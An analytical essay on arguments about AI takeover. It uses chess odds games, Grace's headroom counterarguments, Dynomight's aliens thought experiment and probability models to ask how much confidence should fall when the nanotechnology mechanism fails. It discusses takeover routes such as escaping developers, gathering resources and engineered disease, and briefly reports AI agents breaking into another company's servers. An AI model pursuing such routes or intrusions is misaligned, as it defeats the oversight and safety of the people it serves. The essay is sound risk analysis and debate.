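The chess analogy fits AI takeover worst in assuming that both sides start with equal material. In most takeover arguments, the AI begins with a copy of itself on a server, while humans control the server, the armies and the factories. Chess players have long made uneven matches interesting by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. These handicap games, called odds games, are the closest chess comes to a contest between intelligence and resources.

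In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six rapid games against Komodo, then a leading chess engine, which started each game without a knight. Smerdon won 5–1. By the usual count, a knight is worth 3 of the 39 points of material each player starts with. Komodo was far stronger than any human in even games, but a deficit of about 8 percent was enough to make it lose badly.

Chess programs have since become much better at winning with missing pieces. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself, to start without a knight or a queen. These versions play publicly on the chess site Lichess. In fast games, the one that gives up a knight often beats grandmasters, and the one that gives up a queen, about 23 percent of its army, beats most club players and sometimes much stronger ones. People do better when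 they have more time.

An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly. Against perfect replies a game without a queen is lost, so the engine has little reason to prefer one losing move to another. The Leela versions improved by learning to expect the mistakes people make. They avoid trading pieces and keep the position complicated. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, Kasparov says that a human who is ahead against a machine has to finish the game more precisely than against a human opponent, and he thinks that some inaccuracy is inevitable.

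Both sides of the takeover dispute can use these games. Intelligence made up for a missing knight, which looked like a decisive handicap in 2020, and nobody needed to predict the winning moves. But how much it can make up for depends on the size of the handicap and on the opponent's mistakes. Against a perfect defender, the program without a queen would lose every time, however clever it was. With only a king, it couldn't win at all, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Similarly, an AI needs some resources to take over, and one that isn't allowed to use the server it is on has very few.

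The world is more like shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. An AI could start with almost nothing and acquire money, computers and helpers, as the low-tech scenarios describe. People may also give it these resources, because an AI with access to a company's systems is more useful than one without. The size of the AI's handicap therefore depends partly on policy, and it seems to be shrinking.

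### Games that cannot be won

In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned a few simple rules will never lose. A superintelligence that knew every possible game could only draw against that child, because extra skill gives no advantage once both players avoid mistakes.

Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' list of counterarguments in 2022, uses the game to explain headroom, her term for the room to improve on human performance. She thinks some real tasks have little of it. Nobody can get more energy out of a fuel than it contains, and forks are perhaps 95 percent as good as they will ever be. Other tasks lack headroom because they are too hard. For example, an AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than we can. If much of politics and war resembles the weather, long and intricate plans will fail for everybody.

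She expects a lot of headroom in other tasks, including contests where it only matters who is better, work where thinking time is the main delay, and anything people do by clumsy methods. Mental arithmetic is an example of the last kind, since people can hold only a few digits in their heads and that limit doesn't come from arithmetic itself. She guesses that there is plenty of headroom overall, though she says this isn't obvious.

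Bensinger, a proponent, gives a more confident reply in his essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He argues that human brains are full of biases and blind spots, that scientists have often taken decades to make technically simple advances, and that AI built for a single task often passes the whole range of human ability suddenly, so it would be strange if science were an exception. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to far surpassing every human player in three days.

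Go is an unusually favourable case for AI because it leaves a lot of room to play better than humans do, its rules are fixed, and its simulator takes little compute to run. Progress was slower in Grace's example of chess, where programs reached human amateur level around the time research on them began, in the 1950s, but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Recent AI progress has been much faster, so chess is probably a poor guide to speed, but it does show that crossing the human range can take decades.

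For takeover, the important question about headroom is whether humanity has a simple defence that works against any opponent, like the child's rules for noughts and crosses. The obvious candidate is switching off the computers, which would work if people noticed in time, agreed on what they were seeing and could find every copy of the AI. The slow response to the swarm at OpenAI is a reason not to assume that people would notice in time or agree.

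### Thirty aliens

The blogger Dynomight wanted an argument with fewer parts for people to reject. In the 2025 post "Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments", Dynomight asks readers to imagine that thirty aliens with an IQ of 300 are on their way to Earth. As Hacker News readers describe the set-up, the aliens have no better technology than ours and don't reproduce much faster than people, and no more ships are coming. Dynomight argues that it would be strange to insist that their arrival would definitely be fine. Dynomight also says it is "entirely possible" that AI with an IQ of 300 will arrive in the next few decades, in which case it would be equally strange to insist that AI poses no risk.

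Nobody could score an IQ of 300, since the scale ranks people against other people, but readers understand it as "much cleverer than anyone you have met". The argument doesn't depend on nanobots, a theory of what AIs will want or an account of how the aliens would cause trouble.

Some readers weren't frightened. One thought thirty aliens without superior weapons would be some cause for concern but no threat to civilisation, and that AI was riskier in many ways. Another replied that somebody rich and powerful might start cloning the aliens. A third said that an alien is different from a computer program, which people can switch off. A fourth imagined that ten years later the aliens would be running the computer maker Dell and crushing its competitors, which would be odd but not the end of the world.

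In a discussion on another forum, a reader suggested a change that would make the scenario more worrying, apparently by letting the aliens multiply as software does. dynomight agreed, but worried that the change would also increase the "surface area of disagreement", since some people think AI will need too much hardware to reproduce quickly. dynomight wanted the scenario that needed the fewest assumptions, even if it wasn't the most likely one.

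Dynomight thinks the risk is "quite large", but says that this "definitely is not implied by the minimal argument", which shows only that a sensible person shouldn't put the risk at zero. To judge whether it was 1 percent or 90 percent, a reader would have to ask how many aliens there would be, what people would let them do, and whether cleverness is enough to make up for everything else. Answering those questions requires the assumptions that the minimal argument leaves out.

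### How much power does intelligence buy?

Grace doubts that cleverness is enough for an AI to win. She argues that humans dominate other animals mainly because they share discoveries and build on them over generations, rather than because each human is so clever. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of millions of other people.

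This matters for what an AI slightly cleverer than any human could do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as clever as John von Neumann on the staff. Grace thinks people often compare one AI with one human and then credit the AI with the achievements of a whole society, a mistake by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

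She also points out that much of a person's power comes from what society allows them to do, such as own property, vote, earn wages and hold office. An AI may not be allowed to do any of this, and the money it makes may go to its owner. Its human rivals would have other AI tools, which narrows its lead. People may also keep it away from important jobs because they don't trust it.

Grace gives examples in which greater intelligence has not brought control over others. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage far short of world domination, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in politics. She also mentions corporations, which have goals of their own and do things no individual could, yet people mostly keep them in check. If someone replies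 that corporations are safe because they consist of humans, or because they aren't clever enough, the argument about AI should include those facts too.

In a comment on an article in The Argument, an online magazine, one reader observed that the mathematician Terence Tao is much cleverer than almost everybody and does not rule the rest of us. Another reader gave a good answer on the proponents' side, which is that gaps between humans are often small enough for other things to outweigh them. Someone with an IQ of 130 may not plan better than someone with 120, but almost certainly plans better than someone with 80. Comparisons between humans are therefore weak evidence about a gap far outside the human range. Grace had already argued that the human range isn't so narrow. In chess, it covers about 2,000 Elo points, while the distance from amateur play down to random moves may be anywhere from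 400 to 2,800.

They also have a good answer to Alice. An AI would not be alone in the Stone Age, because it would have read most of what people have written down. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, an essay on a personal blog, calculates that ten thousand copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do nearly 300 years of work in a day. Bensinger makes the same reply with a nation of fast scientists, and Karnofsky with a population of copies. All three describe many AIs rather than a single genius, and Grace says a society of AIs would be needed.

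Grace accepts much of this. She thinks AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, so given her point about society, they might be at least as well placed as the simple story suggests. In her view, the outcome depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total and how much of it they direct towards their own goals. AIs with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but AIs with the total ability of a million modern civilisations probably could. She concludes that it is reasonable to worry about AI, but does not see how anybody becomes nearly certain of disaster.

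Elephants and gnats are her weakest example. Elephants have no interest in ruling gnats and no technology for doing so. Humans have tried hard to get rid of rats and mosquitoes and failed, but those animals still don't decide what happens to the planet.

### The premise that has to carry the weight

The mechanism-free argument proves that an AI will probably win if it has a large enough advantage in the whole conflict, after allowing for what each side starts with, and if we have no defence that works regardless of the opponent. We don't need to know how it would win to conclude this. Somebody who rejects the conclusion because no one can name the winning move makes the same mistake as a beginner who expects to beat Stockfish because nobody can say how Stockfish will win.

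The argument assumes, but does not prove, that beyond some point general intelligence gives enough real-world power to overcome humanity's head start. The chess analogy illustrates this premise but can't support it, because in chess we already know the players' ratings.

The gap between the two claims affects how confident anyone should be. Suppose you think that either the AI's advantage would be worth 800 Elo points after every handicap, or humanity's head start would make the sides about equal. Treating the expected score as a chance of winning, the AI has a 99 percent chance in the first case and 50 percent in the second. If you think the two cases are equally likely, its chance is about 75 percent. To reach 90 percent, you would have to be at least 82 percent sure of the 800-point case. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at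 more than 90 percent, and that figure also includes the chances that somebody builds a superintelligence and that its goals are wrong.

These numbers are invented, and a third case in which the AI is the underdog would lower the total further. Anyone who puts the AI's chance at 99 percent must have strong reasons to believe in the 800-point advantage, because the unpredictability of its moves doesn't justify that figure. The best reasons available are about particular things, such as how many copies could run, how fast they could learn from experiments, and how many of the pieces people would give them.

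## How much should confidence fall when a proposed mechanism fails?

Readers of titotal's post on diamondoid nanobots argued about this by telling stories about a sinking ship. One reader said an AI wouldn't need diamondoid machines to kill everybody because heavily engineered bacteria would be enough. A critic thought people should pay more attention when the mechanism changes like that.

In the critic's story, Alice warns ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert on heat and steel, explains why the boilers are sound. Alice then says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The critic acknowledged that Alice could still be right, but thought anyone who noticed the switch should trust her forecast somewhat less, particularly if she had founded the group that warns people about the ship.

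Somebody answered that Alice's theory had been sabotage all along. An exploding boiler was one possible reply to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship, but she had other reasons for expecting the ship to sink. The critic replied that if Alice warns about a lone saboteur and says "the boilers" every time someone asks how he would do it, then learning that a lone saboteur can't blow up the boilers is still some evidence that he is less dangerous than she thought.

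A defender of Alice then recast the saboteur as MacGyver, the television hero who gets out of trouble with whatever is lying around. In this version, which parodies *AGI Ruin* and titotal's reply to it, Alice publishes 43 reasons to expect disaster and offers the boilers as her lower-bound example. Bob replies at length that MacGyver would have trouble getting past the second guard, and admits that he is partly guessing. The defender would now think an explosion a little less likely. But the defender thought that someone who had put the chance of MacGyver sinking the ship at 56.4 percent would still put it at 56.4 percent after reading Bob, because the boilers were only an example. The defender also asked how much the critic meant by "somewhat".

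When a proposed mechanism fails, how much confidence should fall depends on why a person expected an AI takeover and on what the different possible mechanisms have in common.

### Saying less

Alice's defender is right that a claim without a mechanism can never be less probable than the same claim with one. Every case in which MacGyver sinks the ship by blowing up the boilers is also a case in which he sinks the ship, and there may be others in which he uses a drill. For takeover,

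P(takeover) = P(takeover with nanotechnology) + P(takeover without it),

and since the last term can't be negative, the total is at least as large as the nanotechnology part. Yudkowsky's old warning about the conjunction fallacy was a warning against forgetting this when a story is vivid.

Kokotajlo's guesses under titotal's post are consistent with the rule. His 50 percent for some very powerful nanofactory includes 5 percent for a diamondoid one, which leaves 45 points for other materials. If someone proved that a diamondoid nanofactory would never appear, and the proof had no bearing on other materials, Kokotajlo should discard the 5 points and rescale the rest. That gives 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47 percent, a small drop from 50.

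A claim becomes more probable when it says less, even if nobody has learned anything. "Something will go wrong on this voyage" is nearly certain, but it doesn't help the captain. How probable a claim is differs from how well the evidence supports it, because support depends on how much the evidence has raised the claim's probability.

A murder in a country house shows the difference. Before finding any clues, the detective gives the butler a 10 percent chance of being the killer, the other people in the house 75 percent between them, and an outsider 15 percent. She then finds the butler's fingerprint on the knife, and judges this 13.5 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is not. Multiplying his 10 by 13.5 gives 135, and dividing that by the new total of 225 (135 + 75 + 15) gives him a 60 percent chance of guilt. The chance that somebody in the house did it rises from 85 to 93 percent.

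The vaguer claim is still more probable, but the fingerprint has raised it only from 85 to 93 percent, while raising the claim about the butler from 10 to 60. Then the cook mentions that the butler sharpens that knife every morning, so the fingerprint is no longer evidence against him. The claim about the butler goes back to 10 percent, and the vaguer claim goes back to 85. The vaguer claim loses what the fingerprint added, but it remains probable because most of its support came from elsewhere.

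"The theory was always sabotage" can be a good reply from one person and a bad one from another. Someone who expects an AI to win because humans dominate chimpanzees, and who heard about nanobots later, should lose little confidence when the nanobot scenario fails. Someone who found the general argument too vague to be convincing until they heard about nanobots should lose much more. The critic made nearly the same point by imagining a world in which people who ask how MacGyver could sink the ship are told only that concrete examples are irrelevant because he is good enough at improvising. The critic would believe the warning less in that world, and thought most people would. A warning that becomes more credible with good examples must become less credible when its examples are bad.

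### Ten ways to sink a ship

Two simple models, both using invented numbers, show how far confidence could fall for a list claim with ten routes to takeover.

In the first model, each route has a 10 percent chance of working, and the routes are independent, so learning whether one works doesn't change the chances of the others.

1. Each route fails with probability 0.9.
2. All ten fail with probability 0.9^10, which is about 0.35.
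3. At least one works with probability 1 − 0.35, or about 65 percent.
4. If somebody shows that one route is closed, nine remain. All nine fail with probability 0.9^9, about 0.39, so the total is now about 61 percent.

In the second model, every route depends on the same condition, which has a 70 percent chance of being true. Each route has a 50 percent chance of working if the condition is true and no chance if it is false.

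1. If the condition is true, all ten routes fail with probability 0.5^10, which is less than one in a thousand. At least one is almost sure to work.
2. The total is therefore 0.7 × 0.999, or about 70 percent.
3. Now somebody shows that one route is closed. If the condition is false, the route had to fail. If the condition is true, it had an even chance of failing. The overall probability of this discovery was 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.
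4. The condition is true in 0.35 of that 0.65, so its probability falls from 0.7 to 0.35 / 0.65, about 0.54.
5. Nine routes remain, and if the condition is true one of them will almost certainly work. The total is now about 54 percent.

The same discovery costs 4 points in one model and 16 in the other, and the gap widens as more routes fail.

| Routes shown to be closed | Total if the routes are independent | Total if they share a condition |
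|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 70% |
| 1 | 61% | 54% |
| 2 | 57% | 37% |
| 3 | 52% | 22% |
| 5 | 41% | 7% |

A person using the second model starts out more confident, so their confidence can fall further. After five failures, five routes remain on the list, but there is almost no reason to believe in any of them.

The total doesn't stay at 56.4 percent under either model. Suppose the defender had given the boilers a 10 percent chance, independent of everything else, and lowered it to 8 percent after reading Bob. For the total to start at 56.4 percent, all the other methods together must have had a 48.44 percent chance of failing. With the boilers at 8 percent, the total becomes 1 − 0.92 × 0.4844, or 55.4 percent. That drop is small, but it is ten times the 0.1 points that the defender had named as the smallest measurable change. Nobody knows their own opinions to a tenth of a percent, and the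 defender was partly joking about that precision.

The defender also remarked that this is common in probability "when there are agents in play". Unlike a boiler, which either explodes or doesn't, MacGyver will try something else if he finds the boiler room locked. If he is so resourceful that some other method would work whenever the boilers would, ruling out the boilers doesn't lower his chance of success. But then all the methods depend on his resourcefulness, as they do in the second model, and the question becomes whether the locked boiler room is evidence about how resourceful he is.

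### What the routes share

The second model fits the fast takeover stories better. Nanotechnology, engineered disease and a hidden robot industry all require an AI to turn its ideas into physical power before people understand what is happening and respond. In each case, someone or something has to make a design work in the real world, where parts arrive late and first attempts fail. If a superintelligence could not do this quickly with nanotechnology, that is a reason to doubt that it could with the other two.

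The psychologist Steven Pinker made the general case against this condition in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by the political writer Richard Hanania. Aaronson had suggested imagining Einstein sped up a thousandfold. Pinker allowed that strokes of genius would help, but replied that science also depends on particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which produce data at a rate set by the world, so "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." Hanania concluded that a superintelligence might still destroy humanity, but would need something like research institutions to work out how, which would give people more time.

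A reader of titotal's post who runs a molecular nanotechnology company also expected from experience that the work would take years in the laboratory, "whether it's done by a human or a thinking machine".

Another commenter on the post asked people to imagine ten thousand of the best engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, thinking about the problem for a billion years with limited computing power and hardly any experiments. The commenter gave them perhaps a 40 percent chance of success, and added that a superintelligence might be more capable still. The thought experiment is a good way to weaken the intuition that experiments always limit progress. It also shows how little anyone knows about the condition, since nobody has observed a mind thinking for that long.

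Some routes hardly need the condition. If a company hands over its work to an AI because the AI does it well, or an army buys robots that an AI designed, people do the building at human speed. A failure in molecular chemistry has almost no bearing on whether a chief executive will trust a useful system. These routes are closer to the first model, at least with respect to nanotechnology, though they share other conditions, such as nobody noticing what the AI is up to.

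The models also assume that a route has been shown to be closed, but titotal showed only that human researchers had got almost nowhere and would probably need many decades, which is weaker evidence. Suppose a discouraging report of this kind has an 80 percent chance of appearing if the route is closed and a 40 percent chance if it is open. In the second model, the report is then 60 percent likely if the shared condition is true and 80 percent likely if it is false. The probability of the condition falls from 0.70 to 0.42 / 0.66, or about 0.64, and the total falls to about 64 percent, not 54.

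Diamondoid machines may also be a harder test than the other routes, so their failure would be weaker evidence against the rest, just as failing to jump two metres is weak evidence that someone can't jump one. If they had only a 20 percent chance of working even with the condition true, while the other nine routes kept their 50 percent, then proof that they can't work would lower the total from 70 to 65 percent.

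A drop of 5 to 15 percentage points seems about right for someone who starts near 70 percent and mostly has fast scenarios in mind, and a smaller drop for someone who mostly expects a slow loss of control. The drop should also be smaller for anyone who thinks the recent carbon-on-silicon experiments have partly reopened the route.

Another commenter on the post pointed out that nanotechnology matters most to the scenario in which everyone dies without warning and the AI needs no human help afterwards. If that scenario becomes less likely and the slower ones do not, a person's overall estimate may barely change even though they now have good reason to expect something quite different. This matters for policy because people have a chance to notice a slow takeover and change the rules while it is happening, whereas only rules already in place would help in a sudden one.

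### The example that came first

The defender of Alice treated the boilers as one example among many. The critic replied that people don't pick examples at random. Suppose those who fear MacGyver draw up a list of the ten clearest ways he could sink the ship. If all ten turned out not to work, anybody would think him less dangerous, because these were the best ways his believers could find. So if one of the ten fails, we should also think him somewhat less dangerous.

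If the strongest route is the one that fails, confidence should fall much more than in the first model. Suppose the leading route has a 40 percent chance of working and nine others have 5 percent each, all independent. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.95^9, or about 62 percent. Without the leading route it is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37 percent. Confidence falls by 25 points even though the routes are independent.

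Whether this applies to nanotechnology depends on why Yudkowsky chose it. He said he chose it because others had already analysed it, which is a reason to use it as an illustration but doesn't imply that it was the likeliest route. Nanotechnology could therefore fail as a mechanism while the likeliest route remained possible.

However, some routes may look sound only because nobody has analysed them closely. Jessica Wen, a reader of titotal's post who had studied materials science, said she would be surprised if this were the only theoretical threat to run into practical engineering trouble, and asked for similar breakdowns of the others. The best evidence on how often such routes survive scrutiny would be a large set of detailed analyses, but few exist.

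Kokotajlo said he would like to see those breakdowns too, but thought she was drawing the wrong lesson. He argued that Yudkowsky was an amateur guessing how to make nanotechnology, and that the failure of his first guess was "very little evidence" about what a million superintelligences could do in a year. They would invent many marvels, and Yudkowsky, if asked in advance, would have been wrong about how to build any of them. Somebody in the 19th century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without being able to guess how it would work.

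This is a good argument because it considers how likely the evidence was whether or not the claim is true. If Yudkowsky's guess would have failed whether or not superintelligences could do the thing, its failure isn't evidence about whether they could. The ship exchange included a related comparison with chess. Suppose you say that MacGyver would win from a certain position, try to prove it by playing the position yourself, and lose. Your defeat mainly shows that you are worse at chess than MacGyver.

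A failed mechanism can also be evidence that the original claim was too strong. If a game position were as overwhelming as claimed, even a weak player might have won from it. The comparison with flight also leaves out birds, which had shown that something heavier than air could fly. The nearest equivalent for nanotechnology is algae, which show much less.

Kokotajlo's argument also applies to guesses that seem to hold up. If an amateur's failed guess is very little evidence against nanotechnology, a plausible guess from the same amateur was very little evidence for it. A person who accepts this argument can keep nearly all of their confidence when the nanobot scenario fails, provided that the scenario had added very little to it.

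### Only one has to work

Many people who expect an AI takeover think the failure of any single mechanism matters little, because their argument is disjunctive, meaning that it holds if any one of several mechanisms would work. Hanania had doubted that intelligence brings enough power to take over the world, but he came round to this view after his readers argued that killing people is easier than controlling them. One reader had proposed a particular engineered disease, and others disputed whether it would work. Hanania thought the dispute was beside the point because "only one way of killing or threatening to kill humanity has to work", and an AI might instead gain control of nuclear weapons, attack infrastructure or blackmail powerful people.

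Sotala (2018) set out the case more systematically in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. The chapter gives several possible answers to each of several separate questions, including how an AI might become dangerously capable, how it might gain the freedom to act, when it might turn against people, and whether there would be one AI or many. For instance, an AI might escape from its developers, or they might release it because competitors are doing the same. Sotala also argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe, defined as ten million or more deaths, with less of an advantage than it would need to dominate the world.

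The wider outcome makes the disjunction easier to satisfy, but some of the added scenarios are not takeovers. An AI that kills ten million people and is then switched off has caused a catastrophe without gaining control of anything. The chapter's argument is also partly conjunctive, because an AI needs both a dangerous ability and the freedom to use it. If the alternative routes to each give it a 90 percent chance, and the two are independent, the combined chance is 81 percent. Any other requirement for a takeover would lower the figure further.

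Soares uses "disjunctive" differently in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He was answering people who thought his prediction of ruin required humanity to hit a small, unlikely target. He argues that survival is the small target because it requires several things to go right, including researchers solving the technical problem of giving an AI the right goals, a leading developer having enough time to do so carefully, and that developer and the governments around it behaving sensibly. If any of them goes wrong, the result is ruin, and he puts the chance of that at more than 90 percent within our lifetimes.

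If the nanotechnology mechanism fails, that barely affects this list, because none of the items is about how an AI would win. For the same reason, the list can't replace the missing mechanism. Failing to give an AI the right goals leads to ruin through takeover only if an AI with the wrong goals could defeat people. If the chance of that is 60 percent, the risk of ruin by this path can't exceed 60 percent, however many other things go wrong first. Soares's disjunction explains why there might be a conflict, but the outcome still needs its own argument.

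A disjunctive argument can reach a higher probability just by dividing its routes more finely. In the first model, ten routes at 10 percent each gave a combined probability of 65 percent. If someone split each route into two versions, such as a disease that spreads by air and one that spreads by water, and gave every version 10 percent, the result would rise to 88 percent even though only the list had changed. Dividing the 10 percent between the two versions avoids this, but it takes discipline because every item on a list of scary possibilities seems to deserve at least a few percent.

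Sceptics can do the same thing in reverse by breaking a forecast into many steps, giving each a modest-sounding probability, and multiplying them until almost nothing is left. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Five steps at 80 percent each come to 33 percent, and ten come to 11 percent. Writers tend to list routes to takeover if they want a high number and steps if they want a low one, although a real takeover would have both.

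Whether the routes are independent also affects what people should do. Hanania, after hearing that nobody can predict exactly how an AI would attack, suggested working out the easiest or likeliest routes anyway and closing them off to gain a little time. He thought research on engineering viruses was a good place to start. In the first model, closing off a route and discovering that it never led anywhere both lower the total from 65 to 61 percent. In the second, the discovery lowers it from 70 to 54 percent, because it is evidence against the condition that all the routes need. Closing off a route provides no such evidence and leaves the AI with nine others, so the total stays at almost exactly 70 percent. Hanania's plan might still gain some time if the AI had to fall back on a slower method, but somebody who believes in the shared condition would do better to look for a measure that blocks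 most of the routes at once.

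## Is the move away from nanotechnology a motte-and-bailey?

People can lower their confidence by exactly the right amount when the nanobot scenario fails and still have argued unfairly about it. A motte-and-bailey is a fault of conduct, in which somebody swaps a bold claim for a modest one under challenge and swaps it back afterwards. Three questions help to decide whether anyone has done this with nanotechnology:

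1. Do the same people hold both claims?
2. Does the bold claim return once the challenge has passed?
3. Do they draw conclusions from the bold claim while defending only the modest one?

Shackel's charge applies to anyone who holds both claims and returns to the bold one. Asking about conclusions also identifies people who no longer repeat the bold claim but still rely on conclusions they drew from it.

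### What the critics allege

Few critics make exactly this charge. The reader of titotal's post who told the story of Alice and her boilers comes closest, but only wanted people to trust Alice somewhat less. Most other critics make a related charge.

The phrase "motte-and-bailey" appears in the LessWrong meme about fast takeoff, a very quick rise from human to superhuman ability. One reader quoted from MIRI's 2021 conversations. In one, Soares described Yudkowsky as fairly confident that there would be no "half-capable" period between shallow systems and dangerous ones. In another, Yudkowsky said his models allowed, but did not require, a long period in which "weird half-able" AIs affected the world. These look like a bold claim and a retreat, but another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky was making a forecast and also saying what he would expect if it failed, which is consistent. Nobody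 in the thread quoted a later passage where he returned to the stronger claim.

In a different LessWrong discussion, a critic applied the motte-and-bailey charge to the strength of claims about AI danger. The easy claim is that advanced AI could be dangerous, which is also true of aliens or large-scale human cloning. The hard claim is that disaster is likely. Many people say that technical arguments support the hard claim. The critic thought that if their belief doesn't depend on those arguments, it is a mistake to debate them as though they were the source of the disagreement. The same could be said of arguments about nanotechnology. Someone replied that a person warning of a flood doesn't need to know hydrodynamics, but should know which direction the water is coming from and how the land lies.

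Clara Collier makes the most developed version of the complaint in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine Asterisk. She worries about superintelligence herself, but finds the book "selectively permeable to evidence". She says Yudkowsky and Soares use the facts when they help and "retreat to the realm of pure reason" when they don't.

Her best example concerns how engineers make AI. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he expected its goals to warp as it rapidly improved itself. In 2025 he and Soares argue that an AI will have strange goals because engineers grow it through training instead of writing it by hand. Reaching the same conclusion from the opposite premise doesn't refute them, because a conclusion can have two good supports. But if someone changes the main reason for a belief and remains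 just as sure of it, readers may fairly ask how much the old reason contributed to it, and they can ask the same about nanotechnology.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a different charge against Yudkowsky and Soares, that they use a "linguistic sleight of hand". They define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The review says these are separate abilities, since an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time without clearing the traffic. Including steering in the definition assumes in advance that a very intelligent system will steer the world.

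The reviewer doesn't accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of retreating to another claim, so this isn't a motte-and-bailey. The objection is also weaker now than it may have seemed at the time. The reviewer thought that language models couldn't act in the world, and that ordinary, readable software did the planning in AI agents. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents divided up work among themselves and broke into another company's servers.

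*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply defending the book, comes closer to winning the argument by definition. The reply says that "It" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence "capable of taking over the world". On that reading, "if anyone builds it, it takes over" is almost true by definition. But according to Kraus, the book describes a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, which leaves open whether it could take over.

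Collier pointed this out in the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, where she wrote that an AI able to take over the world can of course do so, but that some misaligned superintelligences may not be able to. She thinks AIs across a wide range of ability would beat human experts but be unable to overthrow humanity by themselves, and that the outcome would then depend on how people responded. I think this is the closest the dispute comes to a real motte-and-bailey, with a bold claim about any AI much cleverer than us and a safe one about an AI that can already take over. But it comes from one passage by one defender, not from Yudkowsky and Soares.

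### Who holds both claims?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence could probably build something like nanotechnology, and that it would win even if it used something else. They make both claims in the material they published with the book.

Karnofsky's argument involves a population of human-level remote workers, which needs no new physics, and the title of his essay says that AI "could" defeat us. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, described a gradual loss of human control in *What failure looks like* without mentioning nanotechnology or biological weapons. Critics can fault either argument, but neither writer has a nanobot claim to return to.

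Kokotajlo is in between. He gives even odds to some very powerful nanofactory, but his worse ending in *AI 2027* relies on robots and disease. He stated those odds publicly to a critic of nanotechnology, so he can hardly be hiding the bolder view.

Shackel's point about cover could still count against these writers if they profess the same doctrine as Yudkowsky, but someone who openly disagrees with the bold claim isn't providing cover for it. Collier's account of the field suggests that they don't profess the same doctrine. She says most AI safety researchers doubt that a single AI would suddenly become able to defeat all of humanity, and that MIRI has become increasingly isolated. Scott Alexander and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers but said they were much less certain than its authors.

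The shared vocabulary gives the motte-and-bailey charge some support. In one forum discussion, a commenter wrote that "the AI x-risk thesis" doesn't require nanotechnology. Another replied that much of the confusion comes from talking about a single thesis. The measures that might prevent Yudkowsky's sudden takeover hardly overlap with those that might prevent Christiano's slow one, yet people use the same name for both. So the first commenter was right about Christiano's version, but a reader could easily take the remark as a defence of Yudkowsky's.

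### Does the bold claim come back?

Yudkowsky never stopped making the claim about nanotechnology, whereas someone using a motte-and-bailey would have avoided it in front of chemists. When a reader asked whether nanotechnology was physically possible, he said yes. He and Soares still argue for microscopic self-replicating factories in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Collier points out that the book's takeover story still includes "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond".

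Yudkowsky also had good reasons to drop the nanotechnology examples much earlier. *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"), a LessWrong post, asked whether molecular nanotechnology was the best example to lead with. It dates from about the time Drexler was trying to restore his reputation with a new book. One commenter compared such beliefs to apocalyptic religion, and said that according to Drexler's old predictions they should have started growing younger by now. Another pointed out that life is already a kind of self-assembling molecular nanotechnology, which is more or less the argument Yudkowsky and Soares now make with algae. If Yudkowsky had cared mainly about presentation, he could have changed the example then.

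His defenders also say that he only ever offered the scenario as a lower bound. This is true of *AGI Ruin*, but the lower bound still depends on the claim that an AI could build nanobots, which is the part that chemists dispute. Calling the scenario a lower bound drops only the forecast that an AI would use them, so it is not a retreat.

Another defence is that the nanotechnology example was never essential. Yudkowsky published his posts about predicting Kasparov's victory without predicting his moves in 2008, the same year as his chapter on protein folding and nanotechnology. He therefore did not invent the mechanism-free argument to escape his critics, whose detailed account of diamondoid research came fifteen years later. The defence is weaker for 2022, when he wrote that the nanotechnology bounds were "sufficient to carry the point". People who found the argument convincing for that reason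 lost support for their view when the nanotechnology came to look doubtful, and they may fairly feel that Yudkowsky should have told them so.

The record is less favourable to the book's defenders when it comes to how strong a claim they make. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, criticised the book in a short review. Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that it seems hard to be more than 90 percent confident in all the optimistic assumptions together, which leaves at least a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill quoted this passage and answered that a 10 percent chance of ruin was neither what the book argued for nor what he had argued against.

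Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made the same point to Bensinger in messages published under the post. Bensinger had said that MIRI cared far more whether people agreed that a slowdown would be good in principle, and that the labs were irresponsible, than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or much worse. Shlegeris accepted that such weaker claims matter most for decisions. But he said the book emphasised "a much stronger claim" that he and MacAskill thought it had failed to justify, so it was reasonable for MacAskill to respond to that claim.

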